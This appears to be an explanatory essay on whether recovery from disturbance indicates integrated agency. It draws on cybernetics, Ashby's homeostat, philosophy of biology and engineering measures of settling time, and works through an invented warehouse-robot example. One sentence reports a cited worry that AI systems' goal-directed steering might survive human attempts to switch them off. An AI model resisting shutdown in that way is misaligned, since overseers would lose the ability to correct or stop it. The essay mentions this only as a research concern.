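# Recovery from disturbance as a test of agency

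## What does the recovery criterion say?

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. Most people agree that humans and animals have it, but people disagree about whether an ant colony, a company or a computer program does. No instrument can measure agency directly, so researchers look for behaviour that might indicate it. One candidate is recovery from disturbance. The idea is that if many parts work together as one agent, the whole should restore its order after a disturbance, while parts that are merely close together should not.

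The recovery criterion turns that thought into a test. A system counts as one integrated agent if, after a disturbance, it brings its own functioning back to within 10 percent of normal. The disturbance may affect the system's environment, the communication between its parts, or the resources it runs on. The test has four steps.

1. Measure normal function. Choose a quantity that stands for how well the system works (the function measure) and record it for a while with nothing amiss. Its usual level and its usual ups and downs make up the baseline.
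2. Disturb the system. Change something on purpose, at a known moment, and strongly enough that function should fall.
3. Measure the loss: how far the function measure drops below baseline at its worst.
4. Time the return. The clock starts at the disturbance and stops when the function measure comes back to within 10 percent of baseline, the recovery band, and stays there for a period fixed in advance.

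Let B be the average baseline level, F(t) the function measure at time t after the disturbance, and h the holding period. The recovery time is the smallest T for which |F(t) − B| ≤ 0.1B at every t from T to T + h. If no T meets this condition before the observation ends, the system has not recovered in that test. The 10 percent threshold is a convention and is not derived from the theory of agency.

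The third step is necessary because a system whose function never leaves the band gets a recovery time of zero, although it had nothing to recover from. Such a system has shown resistance, meaning that its function barely falls, which is a different property from the ability to recover.

### Ten robots in a warehouse

In an invented example, ten robots carry parcels from shelves to a loading bay, and together they deliver 100 parcels an hour on an ordinary day. Each robot broadcasts by radio which parcel it is going to fetch and which aisles it has found blocked. The fleet shares five charging points. The natural function measure is parcels delivered per hour, the baseline is about 100, and the recovery band runs from 90 to 110.

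For an environmental disturbance, the experimenter drops a pallet across the main aisle and leaves it there. Deliveries fall to 60 an hour while robots drive up to the pallet and turn back. Then the robots start to use the side aisles and the rate climbs. It passes 90 an hour 25 minutes after the pallet fell, and stays above 90. The loss is 40 percent and the recovery time is 25 minutes.

To disturb communication, the experimenter jams the radio. Two robots may then set off for the same parcel, and one comes back empty. To recover, the fleet has to divide the work some other way, for instance by having each robot keep to its own stretch of shelves. To disturb resources, the experimenter switches off three of the five charging points. Robots queue, some run out of charge, and deliveries can return to normal only if the fleet spreads its charging over the day or wastes less power.

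The word "own" in the criterion matters here. If a warehouse worker drags the pallet away, deliveries go straight back to 100 and the clock stops, but the robots have restored nothing.

### Agents, and agents made of parts

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers evaluate artificial agents and found no standard definition of "agent". They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that emphasizes language models directing their own processes and use of tools. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it runs, with bounded resources, in an environment that is not fully specified. Some theorists of biology use a stricter definition. For López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026),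 in *A Matter of Time*, a system that keeps itself viable is goal-directed, but it is an agent only if something inside it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with the environment accordingly.

The recovery criterion can work with a modest definition of an agent as a system that acts towards goals and adjusts what it does when circumstances change what its actions achieve. Whether a system counts as an agent still depends on the definition chosen. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. When researchers cut that route, it soon finds the second-best one, which is a clear recovery. Hallgren writes that a control theorist sees a feedback system correcting its errors and grants it minimal agency, while a developmental biologist sees plain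 goal-directed behaviour. A cognitive scientist might deny it agency altogether, since it has no memory system and no representation of a goal. All three accept the same observation, so more disturbance experiments of the same kind would not settle their disagreement. A recovery test can only help someone who has already defined what they mean by an agent.

An integrated agent is a system whose parts act towards goals as one unit, rather than each acting alone. Ten robots that divide the work among themselves and ten robots that each follow a private list may both deliver 100 parcels an hour, so their baseline performance doesn't distinguish them, but their response to disturbance is supposed to. Jennifer Leaf, in a research poster on resilience in autonomous systems, calls this kind of integration cohesion, meaning that components coordinate their actions to restore the system as a unified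 whole. According to *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025), a group can act towards a collective goal without being collectively aware of it. An ant colony is an obvious candidate. *A Phylogeny of Agents* points out that a colony adapts if someone moves its food or blocks a path, while the simple rules that each ant follows stay the same. What exactly turns such a collection into a single agent is an open problem, and Jan Kulveit admits in the dialogue *Hierarchical Agency* that he has no satisfactory answer yet.

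The system's boundary has to be defined before the test begins. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of an experiment's specification, along with the scale of observation and the time allowed. They note that calling something an agent does not reveal its boundary. Suppose a central computer in the warehouse plans the new routes after the pallet falls. If the boundary includes the computer, the fleet has restored its own deliveries, but if it includes only the ten robots, something outside the system has done the repair, much as the worker did.

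### Other things called coherence

In the recovery criterion, "coherence maintenance" means keeping a system's parts working together in an organised way, or restoring that organisation, when something disrupts it. Writers on agency also use "coherence" for at least two other things that they tie to agency, so the senses are easy to confuse.

In decision theory, coherence is a property of preferences. The post *Agency and Coherence* quotes an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a trader gives five apples for something on Monday, swaps it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the two oranges for four apples. The trader ends up one apple poorer, and anyone who could repeat the cycle could take the trader's whole stock. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that an agent nobody can exploit like this chooses as if it were maximising a utility function, a single scale of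 value. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* says informally that a system acts agent-like if you can't pump resources out of it. The other would add "with respect to you", because a system that one trader cannot exploit may still lose to another.

The second sense concerns policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation. It would be natural to call a policy coherent if it is the best possible one for some reward function, that is, for some assignment of points to what happens. But every policy is the best for some reward function if the function may be as contrived as one likes. The 2024 post *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* gets round this with a ratio. Imagine two ways to produce a policy: draw one at random from all possible policies, or draw a reward function at random, with some preference for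 simple ones, and then pick a policy that is optimal for it. The coherence of a policy π is

P(π | reward drawn first) / P(π | policy drawn directly).

The chance of drawing a given policy directly is one divided by the number of possible policies. The chance of arriving at it by way of a reward function is hard to compute, because very few reward functions make any given policy optimal. The post therefore uses a classifier to estimate the ratio of the second chance to the first. It generates half of a large sample of policies each way and trains the classifier to guess how each one was produced. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p / (1 − p) by Bayes' theorem, so a policy with p = 0.9 scores 9. In small random environments, the most informative feature was how often a policy left the system in the same state.

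Neither calculation involves a disturbance, a loss or a return. The warehouse fleet might get deliveries back to 95 within minutes of the pallet falling and still trade charging slots in a circle that wastes power every night. A single robot with perfectly consistent preferences might stop for good when its one wheel motor burns out. The post on policies does, though, start from an intuitive picture of AI systems that robustly steer the world towards certain configurations, and it cites the worry that such steering might survive human attempts to switch the system off. That robustness is close to what a recovery test measures, but the ratio does not include it.

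Lassiter and Bent's "temporal coherence" is closer to the recovery criterion. It is one of their five dimensions of agency, along with environmental interaction, learning, autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. They use the term to mean logical consistency across an AI system's memory, context and intent, and they explicitly connect it with a return to a stable state after disturbance. In their account the system recovers an internal state, such as the meaning it attaches to a concept, whereas the recovery criterion is about the work that the parts get done together.

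### A rule without an author

No published work seems to state the whole criterion, though parts of it have been published, mostly in work with other aims. No study seems to have validated 10 percent as a mark of agency.

The timing comes closest to standard practice. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares runs with and without a disruption and marks its onset, the point of greatest degradation, and the end of recovery. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a maximum time in which agents must recover and a minimum time for which the recovered behaviour must last. It counts recovery as complete only when every agent acts optimally, which is far stricter than a 10 percent band. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) measures how much welfare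 groups of people and groups of language-model agents lose under disruption and how fast they regain it, with and without communication. All three papers assume that the participants are agents and study how well they cope as a group.

An earlier paper, *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), also deals with integration. It models an agent of two connected units and tunes it to maximise integrated information, a measure of how far the parts work as a whole beyond what each does separately. It does this in five environments that differ in how strongly they couple to the agent. The tuned agent stays integrated over a wide range of couplings. But an optimisation procedure set its parameters beforehand, and the experiment compares environments rather than breaking the agent's integration and measuring how long it takes to recover.

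The closest match in wording may be *Entrainment-Coherence ABM*, a personal project page that describes a computer simulation of collectives under repeated stress. It predicts that collectives that preserve their internal diversity will be disrupted less and recover faster than collectives whose members act in unison. This prediction is about which forms of coordination survive stress, and it doesn't settle whether a collective that survives is therefore an agent.

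### Necessary, sufficient, or merely evidence

"An integrated agent restores its own functioning" can mean three quite different things, and they stand or fall separately.

The recovery criterion can mean that recovery is necessary: every integrated agent recovers, so a fleet that stays at 60 parcels an hour is not an integrated agent. A single integrated agent that failed to recover would refute this. The criterion can also mean that recovery is sufficient, so that anything that returns to the band is an integrated agent. This second claim is doubtful, because López-Díaz and Gershenson find the view that identifies agency with self-stabilisation too permissive, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

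The two claims are independent, and a result from LuValle and colleagues offers a parallel. They prove that success in a simple control task requires causal information to flow from sensor to actuator, provided that the challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses, and have no other causal route to the output. But they also construct controllers with identical information profiles, one of which succeeds where the other fails, so the information flow is necessary for this kind of regulation but does not guarantee it. Similarly, a thermostat wired backwards passes on as much information about the temperature as a working one, but heats the room when it is already hot.

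On the weakest reading, recovery is evidence of integrated agency. This requires only that integrated agents recover from the same disturbance more often than other systems do, and a larger difference makes the evidence stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the robot fleet a 50 percent chance of being an integrated agent and thinks 80 percent of integrated agents would recover from a blocked aisle. If 60 percent of loose collections would also recover, a successful recovery raises the probability to only about 57 percent. If just 10 percent of loose collections would, it raises the probability to about 89 percent. Even when the recovery rate for agents is fixed, the strength of the evidence depends on how often other systems recover.

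## Why would recovery from disturbance be a sign of agency?

The oldest reason to expect agents to recover from disturbance more often than other things comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, which took shape in the 1940s. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that one of the field's central papers grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. Engineers were building machines that followed targets, so it made sense to ask whether purpose had a mechanical explanation.

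### Purpose as the correction of errors

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by observing it from outside, ignoring the mechanism. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because it runs in perfect order without heading for any final condition.

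They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. They make the idea more precise by turning to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only when it works this way.

Feedback is hard to see when nothing goes wrong. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives the example of a snake, which may strike at a frog so fast that no signal about the frog could reach its muscles in time to alter the movement. A cat chasing a mouse has time to adjust. If the prey sits still, both attacks may succeed and look equally well aimed, but if it jumps partway through, the snake misses and the cat changes course. The basic reason for disturbing a system is that an undisturbed success doesn't reveal whether errors influence what the system does.

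Feedback doesn't guarantee recovery, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When these patients try to lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings from side to side, more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. The researchers compare this to a machine that overshoots its target, corrects too hard and overshoots further the other way.

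Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote about living organisms and cybernetic systems, wanted a definition of goal-directedness that an observer could check without assuming any conscious purpose. He called the relation he arrived at directive correlation. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, explain his scheme with a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird may come from various angles and the wind may blow in various directions. These disturbances affect the flight of the bird and the shot, and they also affect what happens in the hunter's brain. Let D be the set of disturbances and G the set of outcomes in which the shot hits the bird. For a disturbance d, let φ(d) be the resulting situation of bird and gun, ρ(d) the hunter's response, and ψ the rule by which response and situation together produce an outcome. The hunter is a good regulator if

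ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G for every d in D.

The response fits the situation the disturbance has created, whatever the disturbance is. *A Sharper Image* (2020) lists another of Sommerhoff's conditions, that the result must be improbable in advance. A gun clamped in a vice will occasionally hit a pheasant, but it won't hit pheasants that come from every side. By the same reasoning, one recovery is weak evidence of agency, but recoveries from many disturbances that each need a different response are much harder to explain as luck.

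Conant and Ashby also distinguish two kinds of regulation, and a recovery test can detect only one of them. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it "demonstrably inferior", because it always lets some error through; here, the blood has to cool first. Ordinarily, the cow's skin senses cold air and its nervous system raises heat production before the blood cools. A recovery test would miss this second kind of regulation because there is nothing to recover from. Similarly, warehouse robots that rerouted the moment the pallet fell would show only resistance.

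### Ashby's homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had earlier built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover even when he reversed its wiring. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) starts from the fact that an animal survives only while certain quantities, its essential variables, stay within limits. Blood glucose, for instance, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. He defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, and he applies this to learned behaviour too. A kitten may walk straight into a fire the first time it sees one, but an experienced cat sits at a distance that keeps its skin warm and moves back when the fire flares up. Ashby built the homeostat to show how a machine could make a similar change in its behaviour without anyone resetting it.

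The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top whose position has to stay within limits. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the magnet's position determines the current its unit sends out. This current runs through coils in the other three units and turns their magnets, so the magnets' movements change the currents that move them. Two controls set the direction and strength of each current entering a coil. With some settings the magnets settle in the middle and return there when pushed, but with others a small push grows and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

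Ashby added a stepping switch to each unit so that an operator wouldn't have to find good settings by hand. Each switch has 25 positions, and each position feeds in a value Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. While a magnet stays within about 45 degrees of the centre, its switch doesn't move. If the magnet swings further, a relay closes and the switch moves to the next position, then keeps moving at regular intervals until the magnet comes back. Every move changes how the magnets push on one another. When the switches reach a stable combination, the magnets return to the centre and the switching stops.

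Ashby calls such a system ultrastable. It leaves each arrangement that drives a magnet past the limit and stays in the first one that doesn't, without comparing arrangements or working out which would be best.

In one demonstration, Ashby took a single unit whose current fed back into its own coil and reversed the connection, so the current that had pulled the magnet back now drove it away. When the magnet passed the limit, the switch moved once, to a setting that happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the first magnet's effect on the second by hand. The switch then reversed the second magnet's effect on the first, which restored stability through compensation, meaning that a change in an undisturbed part made up for the change in the disturbed one.

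He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, and the switches reached a new stable combination. When he took the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because the new combination was stable only with the fibre in place.

Recovery time in such a machine depends partly on luck. If a fraction p of the combinations were stable and every switch movement were a fresh random draw, the search would take 1/p movements on average, or four if a quarter were stable. A particular search could still take one movement or twenty.

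Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If engineers connect the pilot to the ailerons correctly, it levels the plane after every gust, and in principle a homeostat would do the same. If they connect it the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected that way would also make the roll worse at first, but only until the deviation passed the limit and its switches began to move. In a set of slides, Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as one that regulates against one type of disturbance and can reorganise itself to cope with a second type. Once it has done so, he writes, we can say that it has learned. Recovery from crossed wires is better evidence of flexible behaviour than recovery from a gust, because it needs a new correction rather than one already in place.

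The homeostat also helps explain why recovery might indicate *integration*. Ashby argues that stability belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts. Two stable systems may become unstable when joined, and two unstable ones may form a stable whole. In a gas thermostat, six effects link temperature to flame and back, and even if a designer fixes five of them, stability still depends on how the sixth relates to the rest. Ashby concludes that stability always implies some coordination between the parts, but this holds only for parts that affect one another. Four unconnected magnets, each with its own spring, would all return to the centre without any coordination.

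### Reaching a target from many starting points

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without mentioning feedback. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a wider set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and it continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a group of people building a house in a sealed chamber, with food, power, materials, a blueprint and good reasons to finish the job. The target is any arrangement of the chamber's contents that includes a house matching the blueprint. If someone comes in at night, knocks down some walls and moves the timber, the builders find the timber the next day and put the walls back. The disturbance changes the course of the work, but the house still gets built. A disturbance that killed the builders would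 permanently take the system out of its basin of attraction. Flint suggests measuring robustness by how many kinds of change a system can absorb and how large those changes can be.

Flint counts the builders, the timber and the blueprint as one system and doesn't require a division between what does the work and what it works on. His account is therefore broader than the recovery criterion. Under it, the robots, the warehouse and a worker who always drags fallen pallets away would together count as an optimizing system.

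Philosophers of biology had already separated two parts of this idea, plasticity and persistence. Okasha (2022) sets out the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of them in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means a system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means it stays on course despite outside disturbances by making compensating internal adjustments. Nagel's example is the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 percent. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock also use persistence and plasticity as their marks of goal-directed systems. The recovery criterion tests persistence directly, but it tests plasticity only if the disturbance closes the usual route, as the pallet does when it blocks the main aisle.

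Disturbance can also help identify *what* the goal is. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright says their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experimenters can establish this with artificial lamps. He thinks the benefit is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha doubts the biological details and considers protection from predators more likely, but accepts that a behaviour can be directed at one thing and useful because of another. Someone who measured only the benefit could therefore choose the wrong function measure.

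*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) adds a point from physics. If many starting states lead to the same goal, the final state doesn't show where the system began. A football in the goal could have come from anywhere in the stadium. The paper argues that the information about the starting point must have passed to something outside the agent. It also argues that whether a system displays goal-directed behaviour depends on what we define as the agent.

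### The argument, step by step

These authors ask different questions, but together their reasons make up one argument for the recovery criterion:

1. A disturbance lowered the system's function, and function returned to normal without outside repair.
2. Most ways of arranging the same parts would not have brought it back, so the explanation lies in how this system is organised.
3. The system acts to return: when it departs from normal, or is about to, it changes what it does in a way that reduces the departure. *(This is the step that needs defence.)*
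4. The correction depends on how the parts affect one another, so it is the whole that acts.
5. A whole that acts to bring about a certain condition as circumstances change is acting towards a goal.
6. So the system is, at least probably, an integrated agent.

The claim that most arrangements would not recover is fairly safe, though Ashby's theory does not support it. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes his statement that all isolated systems whose present state determines the next one go towards states of equilibrium. If that were true, recovery would be common and would tell us little. The page calls Ashby's claim an overstatement, since some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states. Flint gives the simpler example of a satellite, which stays in its new orbit if something nudges it out of the old one.

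A system's return to a state needs an explanation, but the explanation may not involve any action. A marble comes back to the bottom of a bowl because of gravity and friction. *Defining optimization* calls this "boring optimization", because most definitions would include a system that simply settles into a stable state, while people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. We have to exclude such systems before we can infer that a system acts to return to a state from the fact that it returns. Ashby seems to have worked on a similar problem, because the index to his journals lists, under *directive correlation*, a 1961 entry on "getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation".

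Nagel, following Sommerhoff, excludes the marble with a requirement called orthogonality, which is meant to rule out results that follow from a simple physical law. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure, but one way to understand it is that the disturbance could have occurred without the response. A pallet can block an aisle without any robot turning into another aisle, so something in the fleet has to connect the two events. When a marble moves up the side of a bowl, the slope already ensures that gravity pulls it back down, so nothing further has to connect the disturbance and the response.

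Another defence is based on whether the system varies its actions to reach the same result. Powers (1989) argues in *Living Control Systems* that organisms can produce consistent results only by continually adjusting their actions to compensate for disturbances. Ashby quotes the psychologist William McDougall, who contrasted a billiard ball with a guinea pig far from its hole. When pushed, the ball rolls until it loses its momentum or hits a cushion. The guinea pig runs back to its hole and looks for a way round or over any obstacle put in its path. McDougall took the guinea pig's behaviour as typical of living things, while Ashby thought it a perfect illustration of stability.

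Flint says another property, which he calls retargetability, may point to something like an agent. Changing a few entries in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place just as reliably as before, whereas no comparably small change will make a marble roll to a different spot. Retargetability therefore distinguishes the two systems even when they recover equally well from disturbance.

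Conant and Ashby prove, under broad conditions, that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a model of the system it regulates. This does not show that anything that recovers well has knowledge of its surroundings, because a real system may be neither the simplest nor the best. Also, by "model" they mean only that each situation maps to a definite response. A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm has such a mapping.

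Most of these defences require an experimenter to do more than time the return, for example by blocking the way back, watching what the parts do, or changing the target. The formula for recovery time uses only the function measure and its baseline. A system that acts to return can produce exactly the same curve as one that merely slides back, so the formula can't always distinguish them.

### How much more than recovery?

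*Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics* (2019) comes closest to treating recovery as sufficient for agency. It identifies an organism's goals with the equilibria it returns to after perturbations, though it already assumes that organisms are autonomous agents. Ashby would accept recovery as enough for adaptation if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. He also describes an anti-aircraft gun that corrects its own aim as both "wholly automatic" and goal-seeking, but he is writing about adaptation and goal-seeking, and doesn't claim that the gun is an agent. Rosenblueth and colleagues would first want to know that the system supplied its own energy and that its distance from the goal controlled its behaviour.

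Flint accepts robust recovery from disturbance as the mark of an optimizing system, but he treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class. He classes a tree, which can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down to the base, as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, similarly describes agents as a special type of optimization process, one that is "trying" to make changes in a way that a ball rolling into a valley is not.

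According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, mainly in the genes, encodes the goal and guides the process. Mayr thought negative feedback makes such a process more precise but doesn't make it goal-directed. Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program, so we must judge by behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Given that distinction, recovery might be a good way to find goal-directed processes even if a program is what makes them goal-directed.

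*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits the 1943 paper with showing that goal-directedness can be a structural property. It argues that agency also requires behaviour to remain directed by intent, sensitive to context, constrained by authority and open to revision through feedback over time.

The enactive approach, which derives agency from the way living things maintain themselves, is even more demanding. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions. An agent must have individuality, meaning that its own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings. Its interaction with those surroundings must be asymmetric, with the agent as the source of what it does. And it must regulate that interaction by norms, which are standards by which things can go well or badly for the agent itself. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, by Barandiaran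 and Rama, develops the third condition. It treats failure as a loss of coordination among the agent's own goals and patterns of perception and movement, so the standard doesn't have to come from an observer or from evolutionary history.

The warehouse fleet could recover from every disturbance in the test and still not meet all of these conditions. It meets the asymmetry condition fairly well, since the robots drive themselves round the pallet. But the owner decides which robots belong to the fleet and sets the target of 100 parcels an hour.

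## How is recovery time measured?

Two experimenters watching the same disturbed system should get the same recovery time, but the basic definition does not guarantee this. By that definition, a system recovers at the first moment from which the function measure F(t) stays within 10 percent of the baseline B for the whole holding period. Suppose a pallet falls in the warehouse while all the robots are elsewhere, and deliveries start to drop only 15 minutes later. With a holding period of ten minutes, the definition gives a recovery time of zero, because deliveries stayed normal for the first ten minutes. The experimenter should therefore look for recovery only after F(t) has moved more than 10 percent from B, but still measure recovery time from the disturbance.

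Control engineers use a similar measure, settling time, for a machine's response to a sudden change of input. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, describes it as the time until the output has "entered and remained" within a chosen error band. Remaining there matters because the output may enter the band more than once. Suppose deliveries take 12 minutes to climb back above 90 an hour, drop again two minutes later when the robots jam a side aisle, and return for good at 25 minutes. With a ten-minute holding period, the recovery time is 25 minutes.

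Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) treat this case differently in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, which deals with machines such as self-driving cars and delivery drones. They record only how long the first return took and how long it lasted, here 12 minutes and 2 minutes, and compare these with a deadline α and a minimum duration β. If α is 30 minutes and β is 10, the fleet scores (30 − 12, 2 − 10) = (18, −8), which means the return came 18 minutes before the deadline but lasted 8 minutes less than required. They use the first return because it leaves no doubt about which return to measure. The recovery criterion also removes the doubt, by taking the earliest return that lasts, but this leaves out the failed attempt, so both returns are worth recording.

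Engineers also measure from a different level, the steady value that the output finally reaches. *Step response specifications*, a textbook chapter from Toronto Metropolitan University, sets the band around that value. A fleet that levels off at 80 parcels an hour has therefore settled, though it hasn't recovered. In *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance*, Todman, Fraser and colleagues (2016), who study soils, similarly time the return to a stable level, even if that level is new. They report separately how close it comes to the old one.

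### Resistance and speed of return

A long recovery time can mean that a system lost a lot of function or that it regained function slowly. Ecologists measure these separately. Theoretical ecologists most often measure stability by the long-run rate at which an ecosystem returns to equilibrium after a shock, according to *Resilience, reactivity and variability* (Arnoldi and Loreau, 2015). A complementary measure, reactivity, is the strongest initial response to a shock. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (Meyer, 2015) notes that the properties that help a system resist a disturbance can differ from those that help it recover. Some ecologists call the return rate "resilience", while others use that word for resistance and return together, so "return rate" is less ambiguous.

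The simplest model of a return assumes that function drops at once and that the shortfall then shrinks at a constant proportional rate:

F(t) = B(1 − d·e^(−t/τ)).

Here d is the fraction of function lost at the start, and τ is the time constant, the time in which the shortfall shrinks to about 37 percent of its initial size. The return rate is 1/τ. Function re-enters the band when d·e^(−t/τ) has fallen to 0.1. Solving for t gives the recovery time

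T = τ·ln(d/0.1), provided that d is greater than 0.1,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a fleet recovers with a time constant of 20 minutes and counts as recovered once it is back in the band within 10 percent of full function. If it loses half its function, it recovers in 20·ln 5 = 32.2 minutes. If it loses 12 percent, it recovers in 3.6 minutes, and if it loses 8 percent, it never leaves the band. The return rate is the same in all three cases, but someone who saw only the recovery times would think the fleet was about nine times as fast after the 12 percent loss as after the 50 percent loss.

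For this reason experimenters should report d, τ and the accumulated loss beside the recovery time. The accumulated loss is the total output lost to the disturbance. In this model it is the area between the curve and the baseline, B·d·τ, or d·τ in minutes of normal output. When the fleet loses half its function, the accumulated loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes of normal output, or about 17 parcels at 100 an hour. It is 4 parcels for the 12 percent loss and nearly 3 for the 8 percent loss. Accumulated loss doesn't jump to zero at the edge of the band, so it includes the small disturbance that recovery time leaves out.

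Metz, Farwig and colleagues (2026) used the same model, with a band of 10 percent either way, in *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest*. They compared 12 working farm plots, 33 plots of forest regrowing on old farmland, and 17 plots of old-growth forest in Ecuador. They measured how closely each plot's mix of species resembled old growth, separately for trees, bees, bats, soil bacteria and other groups. Bees on cacao plantations kept 42 percent of the normal similarity, so d was 0.58, and after farming stopped the similarity returned at a rate of 0.097 a year. The formula gives a recovery time of ln(5.8)/0.097, or about 18 years.

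Ground birds on the cacao plantations lost all their similarity to old growth, and their predicted recovery time was 85 years. Bacteria at a depth of 10 centimetres lost only 12 percent, barely enough to leave the band, but showed no return, so their predicted recovery time was over 300 years. Metz and colleagues found no correlation between resistance and return rate across the groups. They estimated that return rate affected recovery time 1 to 2.5 times as much as resistance did.

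Recovery time and accumulated loss can also rank systems differently. In a simulation in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, twelve agents repeatedly choose among 16 actions with uncertain rewards. At step 1,400 the rewards change so that a different action becomes the best. In one group, agents keep sharing their reward statistics with their neighbours, and in another, each agent learns alone. The sharing group recovered faster, but with moderate noise its rewards fell further at first and it lost more in total. Its agents initially relied on outdated shared estimates, but once a few of them had found the new best action, information about it spread quickly. With noisier rewards, the agents that learned alone lost more. An experimenter looking for signs of integration therefore needs to measure both recovery time and accumulated loss.

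### The width of the band

Engineers use bands narrower than 10 percent. Toronto Metropolitan University gives 5 or 2 percent, and lecture notes from Portland State University use 2 percent but describe 5 percent as also popular. For a band of width b, the exponential model gives a recovery time of τ·ln(d/b). The choice of b can change which of two systems recovers first. Suppose fleet A loses half its function and has a time constant of 20 minutes, while fleet B loses 15 percent and has a time constant of 60 minutes.

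| | Within 10% | Within 5% | Within 2% | Accumulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 32.2 min | 46.1 min | 64.4 min | 10 min of normal output |
| Fleet B | 24.3 min | 65.9 min | 120.9 min | 9 min of normal output |

Fleet B recovers first with a 10 percent band because it starts just outside that band, but fleet A recovers first with a band of 5 or 2 percent. The order switches at about 8.2 percent, so a small change in the chosen band can reverse the comparison.

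Metz and colleagues chose 10 percent, in line with earlier work on tropical forests by Poorter and colleagues, because it allows for natural variation among old-growth forests but is close enough to normal to count as full recovery. Todman and colleagues use a rule that corresponds to roughly a 95 percent return, and they call the choice subjective. These thresholds come from studies of forests and soils, so someone testing for agency should choose the band before the test, based on how much function normally varies, and then check whether the conclusion holds with a band half or twice as wide.

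### Noise and the holding period

Real readings scatter around the true level of function. Suppose a fleet is stuck at 80 percent of baseline, and its readings follow a bell curve around that level with a standard deviation of 15 percent of baseline. Each reading then has a 23 percent chance of falling in the band between 90 and 110 percent. Someone who takes ten independent readings and counts any one in the band as a recovery will wrongly declare a recovery with probability 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or 93 percent.

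A holding period guards against this mistake, because the chance that five readings in a row fall in the band is 0.23⁵, less than one in a thousand. But the scatter would also make most runs of a fully recovered fleet count as failures. If function is back at exactly 100 percent, a single reading falls in the band only half the time, and five in a row do so about 3 percent of the time.

Averaging helps with both problems. The mean of nine independent readings has a standard deviation of 5 percent. It falls in the band about 95 percent of the time if the fleet has recovered, and about 2 percent of the time if the fleet is stuck at 80. However, averaging over nine minutes makes the recovery time less exact. Readings taken close together are also rarely independent. A traffic jam that lowers one minute's deliveries will probably lower the next minute's too, so nine such readings carry less information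 than nine independent ones.

Todman and colleagues recommend taking at least twelve measurements in each test, over the expected response period. Two of the soil data sets they analysed had only five, taken between 1 and 28 days after researchers heated the soil.

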